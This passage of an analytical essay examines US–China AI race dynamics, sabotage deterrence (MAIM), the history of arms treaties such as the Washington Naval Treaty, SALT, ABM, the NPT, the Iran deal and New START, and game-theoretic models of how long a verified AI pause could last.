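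If one state slows its AI development, it might persuade its rival to do the same, and the follower might need many more months before it could deploy anything dangerous. The leader could use those months for safety work. But a state that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to hurry, and that reason gets stronger as the possible disaster gets worse.

The size of the loser's share also matters. A follower that will soon catch up should get more than nothing, which makes going first less attractive. With the same numbers, the dangerous range changes as follows:

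| Loser's share of the value | A state races if the AI is worth more than | Deploying it pays if the AI is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 30% | 31 | 196 |
| 45% | 125 | 250 |
| 47.6% | 262.5 | 262.5 |

A temporary lead would therefore help, but not by much unless the loser ended up with nearly half.

The threat of sabotage could restrain a state where the fear of an accident did not, because sabotage mainly harms the state that tries to go first. In the example with no sharing, the threat of a certain extra loss of 100 for the first state would raise its threshold for racing from 12.5 to 137.5. States would then race only when deploying the AI would benefit them on average, even after counting their own losses from a possible accident. The paper makes the same argument for large deposits that developers would forfeit if they deployed AI without a safety certificate.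 The threat would have less effect if rivals doubted it.

### A follower that can afford to wait

A follower that expects to catch up has less reason to carry out its threat, and the leader knows this. By the earlier calculation, a follower that saw a risk of 1 per cent a month would wait up to about five months rather than lose 5 per cent of what it had at stake by carrying out sabotage. If it expected to catch up in four months, sabotage would not be worthwhile even at this small loss.

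This is less of a problem for MAIM because a small, stable gap also gives the follower less to fear. A commenter defending MAIM in reply to Wildeford and Delaney makes this point, but warns that a recursion could turn a gap of a few months into a very large difference in capability. If the risk rose to 10 per cent a month, even a four-month window would carry a total risk of about a third, enough to justify a war that did the follower damage equal to 30 per cent of what it stood to lose. The threat of sabotage may therefore seem empty for years and then suddenly become credible.

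A lead can also be temporary over one rival and permanent over another. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little chance of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in this position might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. An American government that reassured itself with forecasts of when China would catch up could overlook this danger.

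### Sabotage as a way to buy time

Sabotage can help make a lead temporary. Suppose the leader's advantage will begin in two years, and the follower needs four years to harden its nuclear forces enough to be safe. The follower would then be vulnerable for two years. Delaying the leader by one year through sabotage would halve that period, and a two-year delay would eliminate it. Even the six-month delay in Delaney's estimate would shorten it by a quarter.

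The same commenter counts stealing a model as a form of MAIM because theft also narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft does less visible damage than an attack, but it leaves the world with two advanced AI projects instead of one delayed one.

The threat of sabotage may delay the leader somewhat even if nobody carries it out. Delaney notes that a leader trying to protect its AI programme would spend time and money it could otherwise have used to stay ahead. It might also hesitate to use its AI in war if it suspected that a rival had tampered with it.

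But the leader can sabotage the follower in return. If mutual sabotage slowed both sides' AI development by a third, a follower that would have reached the leader's present level in nine months would need thirteen and a half. Sabotage is therefore most useful to a follower that can spend the extra time on something the leader cannot easily disrupt, such as decoys or a better-hidden nuclear force.

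### When the threat expires

Sabotage will probably become harder. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence could slow AI progress for a while but not halt it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving outside the largest data centres. If the computing power needed to reach a given level keeps falling sixfold a year, a system that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 next year, 2,800 the year after and fewer than 500 in three years. A rival would find 500 chips much harder to locate than 100,000. The decline might slow under MAIM, since researchers also use large data centres to test new methods, but it probably wouldn't stop.

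Better defences could also block the safer kinds of sabotage first. AI systems that find and fix security flaws may protect a project against cyberattacks while its buildings remain vulnerable to missiles. The follower would then have to choose between doing nothing and risking a nuclear war. *Against racing to AGI* warns that this would be dangerously unstable, particularly if a state believed its rival was hiding its best AI.

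A follower can be tempted to carry out a threat of sabotage because the threat is about to expire. Suppose that waiting carries a total risk of 20 per cent that the follower will lose everything it has at stake. Sabotaging the leader's programme this year would lose it 5 per cent of that stake. Next year the programme will be well protected, and stopping it will mean a war that loses the follower 30 per cent. Sabotage is therefore worthwhile this year, but no attack will be worthwhile next year. The leader's effort to protect its programme could lead the follower to attack before the protection is in place.

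Supporters of MAIM would respond by discouraging heavy protection. For example, one state could threaten to attack if the other started building a large underground data centre. Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium and Frelinger and Mueller's proposed strategy would instead harden AI projects against attack. Hardening seems safer if both sides have a secure second strike, because a false alarm is less likely to lead to war. But if the follower doubts that its nuclear forces will survive, hardening by the leader takes away one of the follower's few remaining ways to protect itself.

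Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could probably block an attack. Sabotage can therefore delay the window, but it gives the follower little protection once the window has opened.

Hendrycks and Khoja intend MAIM to last only "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. Delaney also thinks MAIM's survival would depend on verification, because without it each side would be tempted to race in secret before the other did. If the threat of sabotage lasts three years but the follower needs four to become safe, the follower will spend the fourth year relying on whatever inspections and promises the two sides have agreed to.

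## What happened to past arms treaties when the balance shifted?

Rival states have relied on inspections and promises before to limit battleships, missiles and nuclear programmes. During each of the six agreements below, either the balance of power or one side's view of it changed.

| Agreement | Intended length | What changed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until two years after notice | Japan demanded equality and the United States began to rebuild its fleet | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed in 1936 |
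| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Five years | The Soviet Union caught up in multiple warheads | It expired in 1977, but informal limits continued until 1986 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | The Soviet Union collapsed and the United States wanted missile defences | The United States left in 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then a vote | Many members became able to build nuclear weapons | Members extended it indefinitely in 1995 |
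| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Main limits of 10 to 15 years | A new American president opposed it | The United States left in 2018 and UN sanctions returned in 2025 |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, plus up to five | China built more weapons and US-Russian relations collapsed | It expired in February 2026 |

Governments that had lost interest in one of these agreements usually left openly, by giving notice or letting it expire. Several also cheated, though mostly on too small a scale to change the balance. The United States was a party to all six agreements, so they are better evidence of how American governments behave than of how states behave in general.

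### Japan and the naval treaties

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed adding more than 50 major warships to the American fleet, which, according to the U.S. Navy, would have made it larger than Britain's. Two years later Warren Harding's administration offered to give up this prospective lead if the other naval powers accepted limits too.

The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922, "The World and Japan" Database) limited each country's total tonnage of capital ships, the largest warships. The United States and the British Empire could each have 525,000 tons, and Japan 315,000, or 60 per cent as much. Japan's admirals had wanted 70 per cent. In return for accepting less, Japan got a ban on new bases and fortifications on many Pacific islands. An American fleet fighting near Japan would have been far from its supplies, which partly made up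 for Japan's smaller fleet.

The parties also planned for change, according to the treaty text hosted by San Diego State University. Any of them could call a conference if its security needs changed, and all of them would meet after eight years to consider new technology. The treaty would run until the end of 1936, and a party that wanted it to end then had to give two years' notice.

The limits worked well in the 1920s. The historian Roger Dingman, in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, describes how governments scrapped ships on schedule and cut their naval budgets. But many Japanese admirals never accepted the ratio, and in 1930 a second treaty, negotiated in London, gave them part of what they wanted. It allowed Japan almost 70 per cent of American strength in smaller warships. In heavy cruisers Japan's long-term limit was little more than 60 per cent of American strength, but the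 United States agreed not to finish its last ones until 1938, so Japan would reach 72 per cent in 1935 before falling back. This compromise got the treaty signed, but it also gave its Japanese opponents a reason to leave while Japan's position was strongest.

A gunman shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi a few weeks after he forced the treaty through. Opponents of the limits then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential positions in the navy. By 1934 Japan was demanding the same upper limit as the United States and Britain. It gave formal notice that December. In the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, the ambassador explained that his government wanted to end the system of ratios altogether.

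U.S. Secretary of State Cordell Hull replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty. He wanted equal security for every country but did not think this required equal fleets. In a U.S. State Department telegram, American negotiators had advised against punishing Japan for exercising a legal right. Japanese delegates walked out of the next conference in January 1936, and the Washington treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

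Japan's decision to leave the treaty is odd because its long-term prospects were worse than those of the United States. Hamaguchi had warned in 1930 that Japan could not win an arms race. By 1941, its navy expected to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength to 30 per cent within three years. These figures don't cover exactly the same ships as the treaty did, but they suggest Japan gained a few better years by leaving and then faced a much worse ratio than the one it had rejected. A state may leave a treaty that protects it if its officials resent the terms or care more about the near future.

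The naval balance also shifted in ways the ratios did not measure. Dingman says limits on battleships and bases encouraged American officers to redesign their aircraft carriers and submarines and to plan for a war without island bases. Japan spent heavily on the largest battleships ever built. A follower that accepts a limit on one weapon may therefore be able to catch up through another, but the leader may also be able to gain ground that way.

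### The lead that SALT left alone

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in late 1969, about a year later than planned. During the delay, the United States successfully tested missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. According to *SALT Treaties*, the United States was five years ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology, and the negotiators did not restrict it.

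The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of missile launchers at 1972 levels. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* notes that each side could still modernise them. A state with 1,000 launchers could therefore replace single-warhead missiles with ones that carried three, and go from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement.

The United States had a temporary lead in multiple warheads and kept them out of the agreement, which left the Soviet Union free to develop its own. It did so and put them on larger missiles. By the late 1970s many Americans feared that these missiles could destroy American land-based missiles in a first strike. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought more carefully about what a world with multiple warheads would be like.

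The freeze was meant to last only until the two sides negotiated something better. The agreement set a five-year term and committed them to keep talking (San Diego State University, 1972). They had no replacement ready when it expired in October 1977, but both said they would keep observing it. In 1979 they signed SALT II, which limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, with no more than 1,320 missiles carrying multiple warheads.

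The US Senate never approved SALT II, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months after the treaty was signed. Both governments still promised to abide by it. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* says that President Ronald Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations in 1984 and 1985 but kept to the limits until May 1986. The five-year SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 thus led to about 14 years of restraint, mostly without a treaty in force, because neither side saw enough benefit in building far beyond the limits.

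The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, is more critical of this kind of behaviour. It argues that the United States tends to overlook violations to protect the process of arms control, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Reagan's two years of delay fit this complaint, but he did abandon SALT II, and later presidents left two other treaties with Moscow.

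### Treaties with no end date

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty on the same day as the SALT freeze, but gave it an unlimited term. It allowed each side two sites, later cut to one, with up to 100 interceptors to shoot down incoming missiles. This left both countries open to retaliation. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer argues that the Nixon administration also used the negotiations to seek an advantage for the United States. Governments can have several reasons for signing a treaty, and some may last longer than others.

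The treaty's text, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts, required the parties to review the treaty every five years and set up a permanent commission to discuss complaints and shifts in the strategic situation. Either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. It had to say what those events were.

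The Soviet Union violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside the country, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only near the border. It admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty, because one radar did not give the Soviet Union a working national missile defence.

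By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, and the American government was more worried about small missile forces elsewhere. President George W. Bush said the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty stopped the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Bush Announces U.S. Withdrawal From ABM Treaty*. The American withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

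In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia, which had missiles that could get through missile defences. Russia also had time to respond, since the United States did not install its first interceptors in Alaska until 2004. But in 2018 Putin presented a set of new weapons, including the Poseidon nuclear torpedo, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

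Other commitments with no time limit have ended too. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty banned. The 1930 naval treaty's limits on ships expired in 1936, but its restrictions on submarine attacks on merchant ships had no time limit (copy in the National Library of New Zealand). The United States still ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

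The ABM Treaty still lasted 30 years, twice as long as the Washington limits, but its unlimited term may not be the reason. For most of that time, both superpowers had a strong interest in avoiding a race to build missile defences, and states are more willing to agree to treaties with no end date when they expect their interests to stay the same. When American interests changed, the United States only needed to give six months' notice and state a reason for withdrawing.

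### Why states choose fixed terms

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bans nearly all of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons and recognises five that already had them. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to last indefinitely, but Italy and West Germany, which could have built their own weapons, objected. The compromise was that members would vote after 25 years on whether to extend it.

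In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses this case to explain why governments choose fixed-length agreements. She argues that states may not know at the start who will benefit most from an agreement, and can learn this only by trying it. A fixed length lets them see how the benefits are divided and then renegotiate, so a disappointed state has less reason to break its promise.

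Here is a simplified version of the argument. Two states expect an agreement to bring each of them 50 a year for two periods, but the true division could differ from this by a typical amount σ. A cautious state dislikes this risk and treats it as a loss of *a*σ²/2, where *a* measures its caution. If the states renegotiate after the first period, they can restore an even split at a cost of *k* each. A fixed term is then worthwhile if

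*a*σ²/2 > *k*.

With σ at 20 and *a* at 0.02, the risk costs each state 4, so they should renegotiate if doing so costs 3.

Learning is harder if other events hide the effects of the agreement. If those events have a typical size of ν, the states can correct only part of the imbalance, and the condition becomes

(*a*σ²/2) × σ²/(σ² + ν²) > *k*.

If ν is also 20, renegotiation removes only half of the risk. It is then worth 2 but still costs 3, so one long agreement is better. Koremenos likewise finds that uncertainty about an agreement favours a fixed term, while unrelated noise makes a fixed term less useful.

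Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had 25 years before they had to decide whether to extend it. A 2011 summary of *Loosening the Ties that Bind* notes that some members had feared the treaty would obstruct European integration, but that this fear proved groundless. Members held a review conference every few years and in 1995 agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

West Germany, Italy and Japan all grew richer and technically stronger without leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They could hold off on building nuclear weapons partly because the United States protected them with its own. Both superpowers also had reasons to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A leading state will usually support a treaty that preserves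 its lead, but the NPT survived because many of the states it held back also gained from it.

Not every member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty kept its commitments. Iraq had a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a member. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would withdraw, suspended that decision, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice to leave, which is too little time to stop a country that already has most of what it needs to build a bomb.

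In a random sample of 234 international agreements from 1925 to 2004, about 60 per cent involved serious uncertainty about future conditions, and more than half of the full sample had a fixed term (Koremenos 2019, *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*). States were more likely to choose a fixed term when uncertainty was high. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in economics, the environment, human rights and security. Fixed terms are normal and not necessarily a sign of weak commitment, and some indefinite agreements last because they require very little.

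The data are less helpful for a case where everyone expects one side to become stronger. In the 2001 model, the parties renegotiate based on what they have learned, while their bargaining power stays the same. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 comes closer. Brazil and Colombia wanted to fix their large shares of coffee exports, while fast-growing African producers wanted theirs to rise. The two sides agreed on temporary quotas and changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent.

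A fixed term can thus keep rising and declining states in the same agreement. But a state that gained enough military power might use it to prevent the next negotiation, which no exporter could do with a larger coffee quota.

Meyer argues in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (2010) that a state that expects to become stronger gives up something by accepting a treaty that is hard to leave. It will therefore ask for an end date, an easy way out or a larger share of the benefits. The follower should be especially keen on such terms, since it may soon be able to get a better deal. West Germany and Italy sought such terms in the 1960s, and Iran accepted strict limits in 2015 on the condition that they would expire.

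### When one side dislikes the end date

For ten years, the Iran deal limited how many centrifuges Iran could use to enrich uranium, and for 15 years it limited how far Iran could enrich it. In return, the United States and five other powers lifted sanctions. Critics objected that Iran could wait for the limits to expire and then legally build a large nuclear programme, with a stronger economy to support it.

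The end date of the Iran nuclear deal had made it acceptable to Iran, but it was one reason President Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, when the main limits still had more than seven years to run. Iran, which had the most to gain from waiting, stayed within the limits for about another year. It then exceeded them in steps, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above the agreed 3.67 per cent and fairly close to weapons grade.

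A shift in power was not the only reason, since Trump had also campaigned against the deal. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (2018), a formal model of agreements made before elections, shows that the prospect of a new government can help or ruin negotiations. A treaty that expires in ten years has to last through at least two American presidential elections.

The power to restore UN sanctions, the deal's automatic penalty, also had an end date, in October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August, and the sanctions returned in late September. The three governments had complained about Iran's conduct for years, but they acted when they were about to lose their best means of punishing it. A state that threatens sabotage faces a similar temptation to act before its threat expires.

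New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It was due to expire in February 2021, and the two countries extended it for the full five years allowed. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that some experts, including Victoria Nuland, had wanted a shorter extension that depended on Russia negotiating seriously about weapons the treaty left out. President Joe Biden's administration preferred the certainty of a full extension to this leverage.

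Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe those limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did too. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

China, which New START did not cover, had meanwhile expanded its arsenal. Some American strategists argued that limits designed to match Russia were too low to deter both countries. A treaty between a leader and one follower can therefore lose its value because of a third state, even if both parties comply.

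### Why arms control is rare

All these treaties depended on the parties being able to detect violations. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also help the inspector win a war.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while the other watches. Each attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Let *S* be what the two sides together save by having a deal, *G* what the arming state would gain by succeeding, compared with getting caught, and δ the weight on the next period. The watching state can use the savings to reward good behaviour. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

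δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss of the reward, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

If *S* is 30, *G* is 100, *k* is 2, λ is 0.2 and δ is close to 1, the watching state needs at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the new weapon were worth 130 instead of 100, that minimum would rise to 75 per cent.

If spies and satellites cannot catch enough attempts to arm, the arming state can admit inspectors, but they may learn where its weak points are. Suppose that inspections that catch more than 60 per cent of attempts would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the deal. Then a deal on the less valuable weapon is possible with a detection rate between 50 and 60 per cent, but no level of inspection makes a deal possible on the more valuable one.

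Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because inspectors could watch closely enough to detect every attempt.

The interwar treaties fit this argument well. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so governments could monitor them with spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, which made limits on air forces much harder to check. Britain resisted inspections of its forces because they would have shown how badly it had run down its stocks. The powers limited large warships but failed to agree on air or land forces.

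Iraq is the clearest example. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the security office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the inspectors to protect the regime, and that American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, though Iraq had none by then.

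Better technology and narrower inspections have sometimes made arms treaties possible. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but satellites made a similar freeze possible under SALT eight years later. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in American factories. They settled for less access and a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing its design. The Iran deal covered reactors and enrichment plants but not the military bases where Iran might have tested explosives for a bomb.

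Coe and Vaynman say that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Failing to limit them was therefore expensive, but the figure doesn't show that disagreement over inspections was always the cause. Domestic politics and a desire for superiority may also have prevented deals, although Coe and Vaynman think politicians fight over arms control largely because inspections are so hard to agree on.

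A shift in power probably makes states more reluctant to accept inspections. When a five-year agreement ends, a state cannot take back what the inspectors learned. If it expects the inspecting state to become much stronger during those years, it has good reason to refuse access that would be harmless between equals. A short agreement may therefore be harder to verify, even if states are more willing to sign it.

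This also limits how much we can learn from the six treaties. States have mostly limited weapons that they could count, such as warships and missile launchers, which usually take years to build. The parties could see a violation coming, and a state still had time to respond if its treaty ended. In 1934 Hull could point out that two years remained for negotiation, and nobody could build a new fleet of battleships in that time.

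## How long could an agreement to limit AI hold?

A government that caught its rival secretly building better AI might have only months to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tries to work out how many. This time gets shorter as the agreement goes on, even while both sides comply.

Gan studies an agreement in which the leader and the follower both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, is an example. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 once AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count each side's chips, and companies could train new models only in data centres that inspectors had audited.

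### Why the time to respond shrinks

In Gan's model, the follower makes progress through its own research and by picking up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed fraction *f* of the gap *G* between them. If the follower's own research adds *a* a month, its total progress each month is

*a* + *fG*.

If the leader stops and *a* stays constant, the follower catches up after

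ln(1 + *fG*/*a*)/*f* months.

For example, suppose the follower is 60 steps behind and both sides advance ten steps a month, so the leader is six months ahead. The follower makes two of its ten monthly steps through its own research and eight through diffusion, so *f* is 8/60. If the leader now stops, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. It covers 41 steps in the first six months. By then it has less left to copy, so the last 19 steps take another six months.

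These numbers are close to Gan's, which come partly from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan's follower is six months behind, gets 81 per cent of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops.

During a pause, both sides keep buying chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. After one year of an honest pause, a follower that started to cheat would make four steps a month through its own research instead of two, and would catch up in about eight months. After a two-year pause, it would catch up in about five. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up as AI improves, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

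Under the simple formula, the catch-up time would be less than a month by the end of a five-year pause like Plan A's. But inspectors who compared the two sides' best models would see the same gap as on the first day of the pause. In Powell's model, by contrast, one side becomes visibly stronger.

### How good would inspectors have to be?

Governments also have to think monitoring is worth its cost. Gan works through an example in which each outcome has the following value to a government:

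| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It cheats, and the other side does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both sides pause | 2.5 |
| Both sides race | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other side cheats | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other side restarts its own programme and both sides race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it works and loses 1.5 if it fails. It is not worthwhile if inspectors have at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time.

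Inspectors have 12 months to detect cheating at the start of the pause, and enough monitoring to do this costs each government 0.86. Both governments should be willing to fund it, because a pause is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race. But as the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
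|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from the agreement after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. From then on, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement could last at least 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but it could not start if monitoring cost twice as much. It would last only 10.9 months if restarting the leader's programme were delayed by two months, or if computing power doubled every three months.

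Gan stresses that these values are illustrative, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for the United States and China. The claim that agreements become harder to police as computing power grows is much more certain than the 18.9-month figure.

A government might also want inspectors to have a much better chance of catching a cheat than the example's 32 per cent, which lets a hidden programme succeed about two times in three. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would take six times as much monitoring at the start and cost 5.2, far more than the 1.5 that a pause is worth. If a state that feared for its survival insisted on 90 per cent, monitoring would have to cost less than a third as much before the agreement could begin.

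The follower in Gan's example also seems too weak. Its own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed, which is what Gan would expect from a country with 1.7 per cent of the leader's computing power. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China, which would put China's speed at about a third of America's. When Gan raises the follower's speed to 27 per cent, the agreement lasts only eight months, and at 42 per cent it lasts two and a half months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but still six months behind, could catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement with such a follower could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

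Two other assumptions affect the estimate in opposite directions. The example counts a follower that passes the paused leader as the winner, but in Gan's simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced AI first. If all that matters is who reaches the most advanced AI first, this kind of cheating is less dangerous. But the example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to catch a leader that cheats. If growing computing power shortens that time too, the agreement could last only 12.4 months.

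### Would both sides want to sign?

In Gan's example, both governments prefer a mutual pause to a race. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when this would be true. In their model, each of two states either races to superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. A state that pauses may still win later. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which harms both sides.

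Let *C* be the cost of losing control, measured against a safe win worth 1, and let *q* be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If the loser gets nothing and both are moderately uncertain about what superintelligence requires, a state will join its rival in a pause when

*C* ≥ 3.5*q* − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

*C* ≥ 6.3*q* − 1.

The table applies these conditions to different gaps.

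| Cost of losing control | Leader has an 88% chance of winning | Leader has a 73% chance | Even chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Only the follower races | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Only the follower races | Only the follower races | Both pause if they trust each other |
| 2 | Only the follower races | Both pause | Both pause if they trust each other |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause | Both pause |

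Roussel and colleagues call these four results Subversion, Preemption (both sides race), Trust and Safe Harmony (both sides pause). As the gap shrinks, the follower becomes more willing to pause because it has a better chance of winning without taking risks. The leader becomes less willing because it has more to fear from the follower. Whether a smaller gap helps therefore depends on how bad both sides think losing control would be. If they rate it at 1, closing the gap makes a joint pause possible. If they rate it at 0.5, closing the gap makes the leader race as well.

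A smaller gap can also weaken a pause that has already begun. With a cost of 2 and a 73 per cent chance of winning, the leader will pause whatever the follower does, so the follower can safely join it. Once their chances are even, each will pause only if it expects the other to. The model covers only one decision, so it cannot show how long that expectation would last.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, use a simpler model with two identical countries. Each develops AI carefully or speeds up by spending less effort on safety. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second is worth *B*. If either speeds up, both pay an expected cost *c* from accidents, misuse or conflict. If *x* is a careful country's chance of beating a faster rival, each speeds up whatever the other does when

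(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries end up worse off than if they had both been careful. For example, suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20 and a careful country has a 20 per cent chance of beating a faster one. A country then gains 24 by speeding up, before subtracting the shared harm. If that harm is 15 to each country, both race, but if it is 30, both can be careful, provided that each expects the other to be.

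The model assumes no gap between the two sides, so it best describes a race in which the follower has already caught up. Speeding up probably changes the odds most in a close race, which suggests that a shrinking gap would make both sides less willing to sign. But a follower that can quickly copy the winner has less to lose by coming second. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, speeding up would gain only 12, and both sides could be careful. A temporary lead therefore makes an agreement easier if the follower can still catch up after the leader finishes, but harder if the follower can only narrow the gap before then.

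Abraham and colleagues also consider repeated decisions. Suppose the chance that nobody reaches AGI in a given round is *p*. A country that keeps to the agreement must then earn more from its AI in that round than it would by cheating, and the difference must exceed

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*].

In the example where both countries race, this figure rises from 1 to 9 when the chance of AGI arriving in each round rises from 10 to 50 per cent. An agreement that holds easily while AGI is far off may therefore break down as AGI gets close. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic and finds that repeated play makes the competition less stable. Root finds some room for cooperation only after adding risks that build up over time and threaten both countries.

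### How much trust does an agreement need?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. If superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race, the paper argues, the race is also likely to cause a war or end with people losing control of AI. It might also destroy democracy in the country that wins, because a few people would control an overwhelmingly powerful system. Each state would therefore rather hold back, as long as its rival did too.

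In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. A state should therefore hold back if it sees at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 per cent. This is why they think inspections can be far from perfect. The argument is good if governments agree about the danger, but a government that values dominance more than mutual restraint faces a prisoner's dilemma.

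Their model does not include a gap between the leader and its rival either, but their arguments suggest what would happen if the gap shrank. In one example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. If China were so far behind that its chance was only 5 per cent, the United States would wait. A shrinking gap therefore makes the leader less willing to sign an agreement or stay in one.

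Katzke and Futerman also say that a state is less likely to attack its rival's project if it thinks it can win the race. A close race may therefore be less likely to start a war, which would remove one reason to avoid racing.

Fear of catastrophe can also make an agreement harder to enforce. In a version of Gan's example, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3 per cent for a three-year pause. A leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the threat believable. On these numbers, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

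### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

A leader could also give the follower a reason not to race. *The IAEA Solution*, a 2022 model by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, examines a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly offers help with civilian nuclear power to countries that give up nuclear weapons.

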